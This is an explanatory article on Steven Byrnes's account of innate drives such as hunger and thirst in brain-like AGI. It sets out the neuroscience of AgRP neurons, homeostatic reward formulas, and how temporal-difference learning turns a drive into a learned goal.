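# Hunger, Thirst and Other Innate Drives in Steven Byrnes's Account of Brain-Like AGI

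## What is an innate drive in Byrnes's account of the brain?

*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, most recently revised in January 2026) is a series of fifteen posts by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes wants to know how people could safely use brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that could do any kind of intellectual work people do and would learn and make decisions using algorithms similar to the human brain's. Six of the posts cover neuroscience, because the programmers of such a machine would have to decide what counts as good or bad before it learns anything. In humans, according to Byrnes, evolution has already settled this through a set of innate drives, including hunger.

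Byrnes describes innate drives in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error. As the agent acts, it receives numbers called rewards, with negative numbers working as punishments. The rule that computes these numbers is the reward function. The reward function for AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, gives +1 for winning the game and −1 for losing it, and the program developed all of its strategy from those rewards.

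Since the reward arrives only when the game ends, the agent needs some way to judge a position on move twelve. It learns a value function, which estimates the reward still to come. The value of a situation *s* is

V(s) = the expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps from *s* onward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A programmer writes the reward function. The agent builds the value function out of experience, and can get it wrong. In model-based reinforcement learning the agent also learns a model of the world, so that it can work out where a plan would lead before acting on it. Byrnes thinks the human brain runs a variation on model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented for machines.

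In Byrnes's account, the genome supplies the brain's reward function. He calls the components of this function innate drives, while some researchers call them "primary rewards". Hunger and thirst are homeostatic drives, which help keep bodily quantities such as energy, water and temperature within workable limits. Other innate drives, such as curiosity, don't regulate any obvious bodily quantity.

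Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who commented on drafts of the series, explains in the magazine Asterisk why evolution could not simply have rewarded survival and reproduction. Those rewards would come too late to teach a young animal anything, because by then it would be dead or would have failed to mate. Food and warmth can be rewarded within seconds, so they can shape behaviour from the start.

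### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. A part learns from scratch if its output is at first no more useful to the animal than random output, and becomes useful only through learning within that animal's lifetime. The second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, compares such a part to a neural network whose weights start at random values and to an empty flash drive, which has nothing to read until someone writes to it.

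He puts the cortex in this class, along with the hippocampus, the striatum (broadly defined) and the cerebellum, and calls them the Learning Subsystem. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain by volume, and the cerebellum about 10%. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. The hypothalamus, which matters most for hunger and thirst, takes up about 4 cubic centimetres, or 0.3% of an adult brain. Byrnes originally estimated that the Learning Subsystem made up 96% of the brain's volume, but in July 2024 he lowered this to "more than 90%" because he decided he had been too generous in including the thalamus and the pallidum, a structure deep in the forebrain.

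Learning from scratch is a narrower idea than the blank slate, because the genome still provides the learning algorithm, the large-scale wiring plan and settings such as how fast each region learns. The idea also doesn't imply that nurture matters more than nature. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can innately judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for producing one. The bird practises until its song meets that standard. It has learned the song from scratch, but most people would rightly call the behaviour innate.

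The Steering Subsystem guides what the learner learns. A squirrel's cortex and a human's run broadly similar algorithms, yet squirrels end up burying nuts and humans end up seeking status. Byrnes attributes most of the difference to the signals the cortex receives from the Steering Subsystem, especially reward, much as a single algorithm can master chess or Go depending on which game it is rewarded for winning.

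### Business logic

Programmers use the term "business logic" for code that directly implements a specific requirement of the outside world. Byrnes's example is hypothetical tax software that attaches two particular forms if the filing comes from California or Texas. Nobody could work out that rule from a general principle, so somebody has to write it down. In *Two subsystems*, the third post, he argues that a genome has to encode a great many rules of this kind, each suited to how one species lives, and that the Steering Subsystem runs them.

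Byrnes proposes that when an animal is under-nourished, the Steering Subsystem should produce a sensation of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduce fertility and growth, and reduce sensitivity to pain. He ties this rule to AgRP neurons, a group of hunger-related cells in the hypothalamus. Grouping these responses makes biological sense, since a starving animal would struggle to sustain a pregnancy and may have to ignore an injury to reach food.

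The only item on that list that is a drive in Byrnes's strict sense is the change in reward, not the sensation. Getting food is more rewarding now than it was an hour ago. Reducing fertility involves no learning. The Steering Subsystem does many things by itself, particularly things an animal must get right at birth or where a single mistake would be fatal. For example, mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run.

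### Why the genome cannot refer to cake

That mouse circuit also illustrates the main constraint on innate drives. Seen from below, a diving bird is a dark blob expanding in the upper part of the visual field. The visual cortex may well learn to represent such blobs, but the genome cannot specify a connection from the neurons that represent them to the escape circuit, because nothing determines in advance which neurons those will be, or whether the animal will have any.

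The same holds for soy sauce, debt and popularity. Any innate reaction must therefore start from a cue that innate circuitry can detect unaided, so the Steering Subsystem needs its own sensory processing. For vision, it has the superior colliculus in the midbrain, while the Learning Subsystem has the visual cortex. Taste signals likewise reach both the gustatory cortex and the gustatory nucleus of the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. Something sweet and rich can thus trigger a hardwired response in the medulla even if the eater has never eaten the dish before, while the cortex learns what the dish was and where it came from.

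Neuroscientist David Linden's book *Accidental Mind* treats this duplication as a prime example of evolution's clumsy engineering. Byrnes disagrees and would deliberately put two sensory systems into an AGI. His argument is good if the premise about learning holds, because innate detectors cannot cover the smell of one particular tree and the genome has no way to connect to learned detectors.

An explicit goal is therefore different from an innate drive. "I want to get out of debt" cannot be an innate drive, because no innate circuit could recognise debt. The goal has to come from drives working together with learned concepts. They are connected through what Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, which learn to send the Steering Subsystem predictions of what a thought is likely to lead to. When Byrnes writes of a drive related to altruism, he means some circuitry that makes people sometimes find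 altruistic acts rewarding, and he doesn't expect such circuits to match English words neatly.

Byrnes holds that all motivation, from hunger to the love of truth, comes ultimately from the Steering Subsystem. People tend to attribute hunger to drives and the love of truth to reason. Byrnes finds this mistake in Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and author who also divides the brain in two but, in Byrnes's reading, places noble motives in the cortex and base ones in the brainstem. Byrnes gives several reasons for his view in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his announcement of the 2026 revision. One is that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns by model-based reinforcement learning, would emit random actions forever if its reward function always returned zero, and would never start to pursue justice. Another is that researchers have found small cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus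 that orchestrate parenting and sociability, just as they have for aggression. The rodent findings are stronger evidence, because the MuZero argument shows only that a learner of that type needs a reward from somewhere, and leaves open whether the brain is such a learner.

### An old theory in new terms?

Byrnes's account may sound suspiciously like the "lizard brain" idea, which comes from the triune brain theory that neuroscientists have since discarded. Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan promoted that theory in the 1960s and 1970s. According to the theory, evolution added three layers in sequence: a reptilian core, then an emotional "limbic system", then the rational neocortex. But the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers, and the theory grouped parts of the brain in ways that match neither their function nor their embryology.

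Byrnes admits that his division of the brain resembles MacLean's, but he divides it by the kind of algorithm each part runs, and says both kinds are ancient. Even in fruit flies, odour signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which handles innate responses. The proportions changed during the evolution of humans. The telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, takes up 22% of a frog's brain, 45% of a crocodile's, 51% of a chicken's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's. In certain parrots it reaches 77%. Byrnes's account therefore avoids the evolutionary error in MacLean's story, but other evidence is needed to show that he draws the line in the right place.

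### How hardwired is the hypothalamus?

In an early version of one post, Byrnes described the hypothalamus and brainstem as genetically hardcoded "to a first approximation". A reader questioned him about the qualification, citing *Water deprivation-partial rehydration induces sensitization of sodium appetite* (2016), in which Pereira-Derderian and colleagues repeatedly deprived rats of water and then let them partly rehydrate. By the end of the third round, rats of an ordinary laboratory strain drank more salt solution, whether or not they needed it, and expression of three genes in their hypothalami was higher by 43%, 60% and 159%. Rats of a strain with inherited high blood pressure barely changed their intake.

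Byrnes accepted the finding and now cites it in the series as a hypothalamic circuit that raises the baseline appetite for salt after repeated dangerous salt shortages. That goes further than the experiment, which reported an association between drinking and gene expression but did not trace a circuit.

Byrnes's broader answer still holds despite that overstatement. Plasticity, he says, means only that something in the brain changes durably under particular conditions, and almost any algorithm has variables that change. He distinguishes learning from scratch, which may involve millions of adjustable parameters, from what he calls idiosyncratic mutable variables. The second kind could explain why mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive, since a single stored tally in the hypothalamus would be enough. A useful way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the mechanism would work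 better if it were larger, which is usually true of a neural network but makes no sense for a tally.

The border between the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem may be unclear in places. Byrnes gives a possible example in conditioned taste aversion, where an animal avoids a taste that once preceded illness. He has guessed that the brainstem or hypothalamus may store these associations, in which case the Steering Subsystem would be doing something close to real learning about food.

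### Evidence from cell types

If the Steering Subsystem consists of many separate rules, it should need many specialised parts. Chen and Macosko (2026) argue in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that it has them, using recent atlases that classify mouse brain cells by the genes they express. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deeper regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types. In learning regions, the number of neurons can grow by orders of magnitude while the number of types stays nearly constant, much as engineers enlarge a neural network by adding more of the same units. In steering regions, the number of types rises steeply with the number of neurons. Swallowing alone requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles in sequence while keeping food out of the airway, and hundreds of other innate routines require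 comparable coordination.

Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the subsystem idea and thank him for help with the writing, so their preprint is not independent support for his theory. The cell-type counts it draws on are independent of him. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) found the largest diversity of cell types in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus, pons and medulla. *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* reports a partly similar pattern in humans, where an unusually varied class of neurons is most abundant in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain and scarcest in the telencephalon. The thalamus does not fit the theory neatly, since Byrnes regards it as largely an accessory to the cortex's learning.

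This is decent evidence that evolution put a lot of specific design into the hypothalamus and brainstem. We can infer much less from it about the cortex, where a few cell types could in principle still carry elaborate innate wiring.

Marblestone relies on the same mouse data to endorse the theory, though he calls it "far from validated in its details". He was already sympathetic to Byrnes's picture because he had proposed in 2016 that evolution equips the brain with many specialised training signals. He thinks testing the theory properly would take very large brain-mapping projects.

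### Does the cortex really start from nothing?

Byrnes is confident that the cortex learns from scratch mostly because he has spent years trying to explain facts about the brain on that assumption, and he keeps succeeding. That record is hard for anyone else to check. He also cites evidence from newborns, including a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who hold that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would reject the assumption because they believe the cortex comes with innate modules.

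The most specific objection came from a commenter, Jan, under the second post. If experimenters sew an animal's eyelids shut so that it never sees anything, neurons in its visual cortex still respond selectively to edges at particular angles, and they are arranged in orderly maps according to those angles. A network with random connections and no training should have neither property.

Byrnes asked in reply whether this held without retinal waves, the bursts of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open. He had already suggested that they might serve as practice data. Jan conceded that blocking them damages the visual cortex substantially. *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex* (Griswold and Van Hooser, 2025) similarly describes the standard view that, before vision begins, spontaneous activity from the retina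 and the cortex shapes the circuits independently of experience. Whether this counts as learning depends partly on how the word is defined.

Some of the order in the visual cortex seems to arise within the cortex itself. The review *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* reports that activity in a ferret's visual cortex before eye opening partly predicts the mature orientation map, and that the young network keeps its patterns even when experimenters temporarily silence input from the eyes. The review describes this as an innate scaffold that experience then refines. Temporary silencing cannot rule out earlier training by retinal waves, but "useless at birth" seems too strong for this part of the cortex. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who pioneered this research in kittens, went much further and concluded that most of the primary visual cortex is adult-like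 from birth, which *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* disputes.

It is hard to tell whether an ability that appears months after birth is innate or learned. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, found such categories at two months of age, but Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

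Byrnes says an innate drive cannot refer to concepts such as cake or debt. For hunger, this claim needs only a weaker premise than learning from scratch, namely that the brain has no map of such concepts in a predictable place. A genome might conceivably connect a reaction to a predictably located map of edge angles, but nobody has proposed a comparable map for cake or debt.

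## How does the brain turn hunger and thirst into reward?

The hypothalamus can detect hormones that reflect how well fed the body is, even though no innate circuit can recognise cake. In *Re SMTM*, a May 2025 reply to the bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold, Byrnes describes how the AgRP neurons respond to three of these hormones. An empty stomach releases ghrelin, which excites the neurons. A full gut releases peptide YY and fat cells release leptin, and both inhibit the neurons. An animal with an empty stomach and little fat therefore has very active AgRP neurons.

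Once active, the neurons affect brainstem circuits for pain tolerance and for non-shivering thermogenesis, in which the body burns energy purely for warmth. An animal close to starving is better off slightly cold than out of energy. Byrnes thinks the neurons also indirectly affect both motivation and the conscious feeling of hunger, making hunger seem bad and eating seem good.

He is unsure about the wiring for those last two effects and marks both of his suggested routes "maybe?". Both would pass through the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the brainstem. The route for the feeling would continue to the insular cortex, and the route for motivation would continue to the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region whose dopamine neurons are important in reward learning. The doubt about motivation matters more, since that is where hunger would become reward.

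### Six signals in a homeostatic loop

Byrnes draws a general homeostatic loop with six signals. His example is a full bladder, but he says the input could instead be the concentration of the blood, in which case the loop produces thirst.

When someone sweats on a long walk, the body loses water and the blood becomes more concentrated. This change is the bodily input to the thirst loop. According to the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, the first neurons to sense it lie in the subfornical organ and the organum vasculosum, two small structures that lack the blood-brain barrier. The loop also has an involuntary output, in which neurons in the hypothalamus release the hormone vasopressin into the bloodstream and the kidneys respond by retaining water.

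Three signals go to the Learning Subsystem. One is the sensation of thirst, which probably arrives in the insular cortex. Another is motivation, which makes the sensation unpleasant and its relief pleasant. Byrnes places this signal in the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. The third forces attention, so the walker finds it hard to think about anything except water. The sixth item in the diagram is the resulting behaviour, in which the walker remembers a café and turns off the path.

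Byrnes compares the difference between sensation and motivation to Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought". The sensation gives the cortex information about the body's state, and the motivation makes that state good or bad. He separates motivation from attention because they can conflict. For example, anxious thoughts are unpleasant, which should discourage people from having them, but attention keeps returning to them. The kidneys' response and the trip to the café both restore water, but only the trip depends on memory and planning.

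### Is hunger a punishment, or is food a reward?

The motivation signal, which is the drive itself, could work by making hunger unpleasant, by making food more rewarding, or by doing both.

Betley and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, found evidence that hunger is unpleasant. They switched specific groups of neurons on or off in mice and watched what the animals learned to seek or avoid. The mice avoided activation of their AgRP neurons and came to prefer flavours and places paired with inhibition of those neurons. They also learned to avoid activation of thirst neurons. This suggests that animals learn to like whatever reduces an unpleasant signal.

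Recordings in the same study showed that the AgRP neurons rapidly became less active when the mice encountered cues related to food. Other laboratories also found this drop, which often came before the mouse had taken a bite. This timing made it hard to explain how the neurons could make an animal eat.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) solved much of this puzzle in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. They used a laser to activate AgRP neurons for an hour in mice that had eaten freely, with no food available, then switched off the laser and provided food. The mice ate nearly as much as they did after an overnight fast. Even one minute of stimulation raised their intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect levelled off at about 30 minutes of stimulation, and a half-hour delay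 before food arrived reduced it only modestly. Mice that had to press a lever for food pressed it 223 times on average, compared with 28 presses on a lever that did nothing.

The neurons can therefore cause hunger that outlasts their own activity. In a follow-up, *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, Chen, Essner and colleagues (2019) looked for the chemical responsible. AgRP neurons release GABA, the AgRP peptide and neuropeptide Y (NPY). Blocking GABA or AgRP signalling didn't change the lasting effect, but the effect disappeared in mice without NPY. When the laser alternated between two minutes on and two minutes off, ordinary mice ate as much with it off as with it on, while mice without NPY stopped eating within seconds after it turned off. Using a virus to restore NPY only in the AgRP neurons brought the lasting hunger back. The team estimated that the signal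 builds up in about four minutes and decays over about 47. Laser stimulation doesn't reproduce the neurons' natural firing pattern, so these times may not hold exactly for ordinary hunger.

The 2016 experiments also indicate that hunger makes food more rewarding. The experimenters gave eight mice strawberry and orange gels without calories, and noted which flavour each mouse liked less. On four days they stimulated the AgRP neurons with a laser for 30 minutes, then offered each mouse the flavour it had liked less. By the end the mice preferred that flavour. They had eaten it after the laser was off, so relief from ongoing AgRP activity can't easily explain the change.

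In a further test, mice with food available learned to press a lever that switched on their AgRP neurons for five seconds at a time, which seems to contradict Betley and colleagues. But another set of mice, which had no food during training, hardly pressed it. This suggests that AgRP activity isn't pleasant in itself and that the first mice had learned to associate it with better-tasting food. Mice in this study and an earlier one would not press a lever to switch the neurons off either, which is hard to explain if hunger works only as a punishment.

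The evidence supports both mechanisms. The avoidance experiments show that AgRP activity can be unpleasant, and the gel experiment shows that it can make later food more rewarding. The two mechanisms may matter at different moments. Relief when food appears could teach an animal how to find food, and the lasting NPY signal could keep it eating. Nobody has measured how much each contributes to an ordinary meal.

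These experiments also suggest that the brain can produce lasting hunger without the route in Byrnes's guess, which runs through the parabrachial nucleus. Stimulating AgRP fibres in any one of three other places made mice eat roughly three to five times as much as unstimulated controls. Byrnes's route could still be one of several, because Chen and colleagues cite another report in which stimulating the fibres to the parabrachial nucleus increased later consumption of tasty food.

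Thirst looks more like a simple punishment. In the same 2016 study, four mice averaged 508 licks of water while a laser activated thirst neurons in the subfornical organ, compared with 3 without it. Stimulating these neurons for an hour before water became available had no effect on later drinking. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* takes the same view in its title. Negative reinforcement means learning to do whatever ends something unpleasant. A Stanford team reached a similar conclusion, which *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst* in Neuroscience News presents as support for drive reduction, the decades-old theory that animals act to relieve bodily needs.

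### A formula for homeostatic reward

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned drive reduction into mathematics. They describe the body's state H as a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as glucose and temperature. Each has an ideal value, or setpoint, written h*. Drive is the distance between the present state and the setpoints:

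D(H) = (the sum over all quantities of |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m determine how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from its setpoints. If an outcome such as a meal changes the state by K, its reward is the resulting drop in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

If energy is the only quantity, with n = 2 and m = 1, drive is the squared distance from the setpoint. Suppose the setpoint is 10 and a meal adds 3. An animal at level 4 starts with a drive of (10 − 4)² = 36. The meal brings it to 7, where the drive is 9, so the reward is 36 − 9 = 27. An animal at level 9 starts with a drive of 1, and the same meal takes it past the setpoint to 12, where the drive is 4. Its reward is 1 − 4 = −3, a punishment.

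The squared version makes a meal worth more to a hungrier animal. It can't explain why hunger also reduces interest in sex, because it adds the squared distances for separate needs, so one need doesn't affect the reward for meeting another. Keramati and Gutkin get that effect by choosing exponents with n > m > 1.

The formula also gives animals a reason to discount future rewards. Suppose the animal at level 4 eats one meal and then another that takes it exactly to the setpoint. It earns 27 and then 9, a total of 36, which equals its initial drive. Without discounting, total reward depends only on where the animal starts and ends, so it could starve for a week, eat its way back and lose nothing. Keramati and Gutkin prove that if the discount factor γ is below 1, the behaviour that earns the most discounted reward also minimises discounted deviation from the setpoints. A learner that only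 pursues reward will then also keep its body stable, at least when its reward reflects the true effects of what it eats and drinks.

### Why anticipation complicates the formula

Water takes time to reach the blood. *Neural basis for regulation of vasopressin secretion by anticipated disturbances in osmolality* (Kim, Madara and colleagues, 2021) reports that in mice, blood concentration starts to drop significantly only 10 to 15 minutes after drinking begins. If the brain waited for that drop before issuing a reward, it would have trouble working out which action led to the reward.

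The neurons respond much sooner. Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016) argue in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking* that animals regulate most of their drinking too quickly for thirst to depend on blood composition alone. Thirst neurons in their experiment responded when water reached the mouth and throat, according to NYSCF's *A Gut Feeling*. Kim and colleagues found that vasopressin neurons respond even earlier. In thirsty mice that knew the routine, these neurons became less active as soon as a water bowl appeared. This response developed gradually over training, so it depends on learning. It disappeared when the experimenters silenced a region that includes the organum vasculosum.

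Keramati and Gutkin had already allowed for some of this. They propose that the brain estimates the effect of food or water from its taste and feel in the mouth, and calculates reward from that estimate:

r(H, K̂) = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

Here K̂ is the estimated effect, while the body's actual state still changes by K. This version explains why saccharin is rewarding although it has no calories. It also fits an older experiment in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then made the green key useless and introduced a yellow one. Animals quickly switched to the yellow key if it delivered water to the mouth, but never did if it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach. Reward therefore depended on tasting the water, although satiety depended on the total amount delivered by either route.

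The estimate deals with the delay, but it leaves open which signal in the brain corresponds to drive. If drive were the firing of AgRP neurons, it would collapse at the sight of food, so the meal itself would reduce it very little and bring almost no reward. The longer-lasting NPY signal is a better candidate for hunger. Vasopressin neurons raise a related problem, since eating excites them before the blood has become more concentrated, while D(H) measures a deviation that already exists.

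### Setpoints and settling points

Slime Mold Time Mold's fourteen-part series "The Mind in the Wheel" treats feedback control as the key to psychology. It describes a mind full of "governors". Like a thermostat, each governor compares a measurement with a setpoint and sends out an error signal. Byrnes agrees that innate drives exist and that feedback control is important, but he thinks this account is too narrow.

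Byrnes uses AgRP neurons as his counterexample. Several hormones act on them over different lengths of time, and the neurons influence pain, heat production and motivation. He sees feedback there in a broad sense, but no obvious component that stores a target or subtracts a measurement from it. Engineers often build controllers with one term that responds to the present error and another that accumulates past error. Byrnes finds only loose equivalents of these terms in the neurons. The slow build-up of hunger in the laser experiments resembles the accumulating term, but neural activity accumulates there, and no one has shown that this activity measures an error.

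In July 2026 Byrnes added a note recommending the term "settling points" and a 2004 paper by Berridge. A settling point is a level at which opposing influences balance, without any stored target. A lake, for example, rises until the water leaving it matches the water coming in. Body weight could stay steady similarly, as appetite, fullness, fat reserves and available food reach a balance. If an animal gets richer food, its weight may settle at a new level, whereas a fixed setpoint should pull it back to the old one.

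Stable weight or blood concentration therefore doesn't prove that the brain contains a setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin's formula can still usefully describe what a good homeostatic reward would achieve, even if no group of neurons calculates the distance to h*.

Byrnes also prefers to describe pleasure as a signal that something good is happening now, with the correction of a bodily imbalance as one important case. He objects to defining pleasure as the correction of an error. Eating a sundae might correct a shortage of sugar and fat, but by the same reasoning a beautiful view would correct a shortage of beautiful views, and heroin a shortage of heroin.

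### The tenth donut

Slime Mold Time Mold reject reward functions altogether. They argue that there is "nothing at all that is always 'rewarding'", because the first donut after a long day is rewarding but the tenth is punishing. They propose instead that governors vote directly for actions.

Byrnes replies in *Re SMTM* that the donut example only refutes the idea that reward is a property of things in the world. In his account, reward is a signal in the brain, and eating a donut when hungry is a different event from eating one when full, just as a chocolate donut differs from one made of mud. Keramati and Gutkin's formula supports this view, since the reward r depends on the body's state as well as on the food. For example, three identical meals in a row, starting from level 4, produce rewards of 27, 9 and −9.

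Byrnes argues against voting by pointing out that people sometimes skip a drink so that they won't need a toilet later. The bladder's governor has no error at that moment, so it's unclear why it would vote. Byrnes admits he may be misunderstanding the proposal. In his own account, homeostatic loops contribute to reward, and the brain learns from that reward which plans are worth pursuing. For example, a slightly hungry person may stay on the sofa because the small benefit of a meal doesn't justify the effort of going out.

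His reply to the donut argument is sound, but it lets reward depend on any internal state, so a theorist can explain almost any preference by inventing a drive for it. Claims about particular drives therefore need independent evidence.

### What would show that a drive exists?

Byrnes doubts that preferences alone can provide that evidence. Slime Mold Time Mold suggest testing for an iodine drive by offering people salt with and without iodine. Byrnes says that even if iodine-deficient people preferred the iodised salt, they might have learned over the years that they feel better after tasting it. A negative result wouldn't rule out a drive either, because the drive could be weak or active only in childhood.

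Byrnes would accept a drive if a hypothesis about it met three conditions. The hypothesis must specify a particular group of cells, probably in the hypothalamus, and what they do. It must make sense as an algorithm and fit neuroscience, evolution and everyday experience. Targeted experiments must also support it, ideally by tracing the cells' inputs and outputs, or by activating or destroying the cells and observing the effects. He considers this standard sufficient but perhaps not necessary.

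Byrnes names two cases that meet it: the research on AgRP neurons and a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which he describes as revealing a homeostatic circuit for loneliness in rodents. He says his own theory of laughter and play more or less meets the first two conditions, and he has proposed a tracing experiment for the third.

For hunger, experiments that activate AgRP neurons with lasers have shown that these neurons change how rewarding food is. The evidence from tracing their path to the reward system is weaker, and Byrnes still marks that path with a "maybe?".

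## How does a hardwired drive become a learned goal?

Hunger makes food more rewarding, but that doesn't explain how someone comes to want a particular cake and phones a bakery about it a week in advance. To explain this step, Byrnes imagines that he ate a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake, two years ago and has wanted another ever since. He chose cake because the innate circuits behind the wish are unusually simple. He also sometimes wants to do a silly dance in front of a mirror, but he says science can't yet trace that wish to any circuit.

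### The first bite

Long before Byrnes tasted the cake, his cortex had been building a world-model, a huge web of learned patterns that predicts what he will see, hear and feel next. The cortex doesn't need a reward to learn these patterns, because it can compare each prediction with what he then senses. A world-model can represent "me eating prinsesstårta" without making the idea attractive.

When he first lifted the fork, he believed the cake would be delicious, but his Thought Assessors predicted only a mild reaction. There may be hundreds of these learned predictors, each responsible for one thing that the Steering Subsystem can use, such as salivation, a sweet taste or a racing heart. When he tasted the cake, the hardwired circuits of his medulla responded to both the taste and his body's current state, and set off a much stronger reaction than the Thought Assessors had predicted.

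The Steering Subsystem therefore sent correction signals to the Thought Assessors. The Thought Assessors receive input from the cortical neurons that represent whatever the person is thinking, so the correction linked the active thought, "me eating prinsesstårta", to a strong reaction. Byrnes calls this credit assignment, since the concept gets the credit for the taste. The genome can't specify connections to learned concepts, so it provides a reaction to sweetness, and learning finds the neurons that predict that reaction.

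One of the Thought Assessors predicts valence, the signal that marks a thought as worth keeping or dropping. Byrnes thinks long-term planning relies mainly on this predictor. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), he estimates that in rodents it takes up perhaps 20% of the extended striatum, which includes the striatum and some neighbouring structures such as part of the amygdala. Each of the others takes up a tiny fraction of one per cent.

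### Predicting a reward that is days away

A fork near the mouth comes just before the sugar, but a call to the bakery comes days before it. The Transmitter's *What is intelligence?* explains why this is difficult. If a learner only associates actions directly with rewards, it can learn just the last step in a long chain. Richard Sutton found a way around this as a graduate student in the 1980s. In his method, temporal-difference learning, each prediction also learns from the prediction that follows it. The error is

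δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the situation one step after s, and V, r and γ are value, reward and the discount factor, as before. If δ is positive, things have turned out better than predicted and the learner raises V(s).

Suppose that the first bite of a cake is worth 10, γ is 0.9, all predictions start at 0, and each error corrects its prediction completely. Each time, the learner has an idle thought about cake, makes a plan, buys the cake and takes a bite. The predictions then develop like this:

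| | Idle thought | Plan | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first cake | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After the second | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| After the third | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The first cake adds value only to the purchase, because δ = 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. The next time, moving from plan to purchase produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, before the learner has eaten anything. The third time, the idle thought gains 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. After that, all errors are zero unless something unexpected happens. For instance, a stale cake worth 4 would produce an error of 4 − 10 = −6.

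Byrnes doubts that the brain needs so many repetitions. Someone who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater has the same idea in mind for the whole thirty seconds it takes, so the pleasure of putting the sweater on can train that idea in a single step. He also thinks people learn very early in life that idle thoughts tend to come before plans, and plans before the real thing. So once prinsesstårta itself has positive valence, all the thoughts and plans that lead up to it gain some at the same time.

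The brain then keeps and strengthens thoughts with positive valence and drops those with negative valence. Because valence rises at each stage from daydream to plan to phone call, the sequence tends to end in a purchase.

### When innate circuits override the prediction

During the walk upstairs, the Steering Subsystem has no evidence of its own that anything good is happening, so it uses the predictor's output as the actual valence. Byrnes calls this defer-to-predictor mode. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits detect the warmth and switch to override mode, in which their own signal replaces the prediction and trains the predictor.

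An override can also end a prediction that has gone on for too long without result. Byrnes takes a possible example from David Burns, who wrote a book on therapy. As a schoolboy with a fear of heights, Burns stood terrified at the top of a 12-foot ladder for about 15 minutes, until the fear suddenly disappeared. Afterwards he loved climbing ladders. Byrnes suggests that a brainstem circuit cancelled the alarm because nothing was happening, and that this retrained the fear predictor. He admits that this explanation is highly speculative.

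The standard formula adds the reward to the next prediction, but in Byrnes's model an override replaces that prediction with the reward. Ignoring discounting, the error is V(s′) − V(s) in defer-to-predictor mode and r − V(s) in override mode. He prefers this version because a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20, though he doesn't think the choice matters much for the overall theory.

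### Why doesn't a daydream win?

In the original version of the cake example, Byrnes suggested that a plan gains more valence the more strongly it activates the concept of eating the cake. Eli Tyre, a commenter, replied that a vivid fantasy of eating the cake surely activates that concept more than looking for a cash machine to get money for eggs and milk, even though the errand is far more likely to lead to eating cake.

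Byrnes came to doubt his original claim and rewrote that part in the January 2026 revision. He now says only that some signals in the cortex distinguish viable plans from fantasies, since people can tell the two apart by introspection, and that the valence predictor learns to use those signals. Fantasies keep some of their value because they sometimes turn into plans. In the numerical example, if only one idle thought in five led to a plan and the rest came to nothing, the average value of an idle thought would fall from 8.1 to about 1.6, while the plan would stay at 9. Fantasies can also bring some immediate reward, because merely thinking about something can trigger it.

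This answers Tyre, but it makes the theory harder to test, because Byrnes doesn't say what the signals are. He leaves such details out partly on purpose, because he would rather nobody worked out how the cortex's world-model operates until AI safety research has made much more progress.

Another critic, in an essay drafted in 2023 and published in May 2026, argues that ordering the cake involves little planning. According to the critic, Byrnes has simply picked up other people's habit of ordering food in advance. The critic likes cake too, but has never thought of ordering any a week ahead. It's also unclear how the brain could learn to connect an order with a reward that arrives a week later. The critic explains most long-term plans the same way, including those of school-leavers who look at colleges because that is the normal thing to do.

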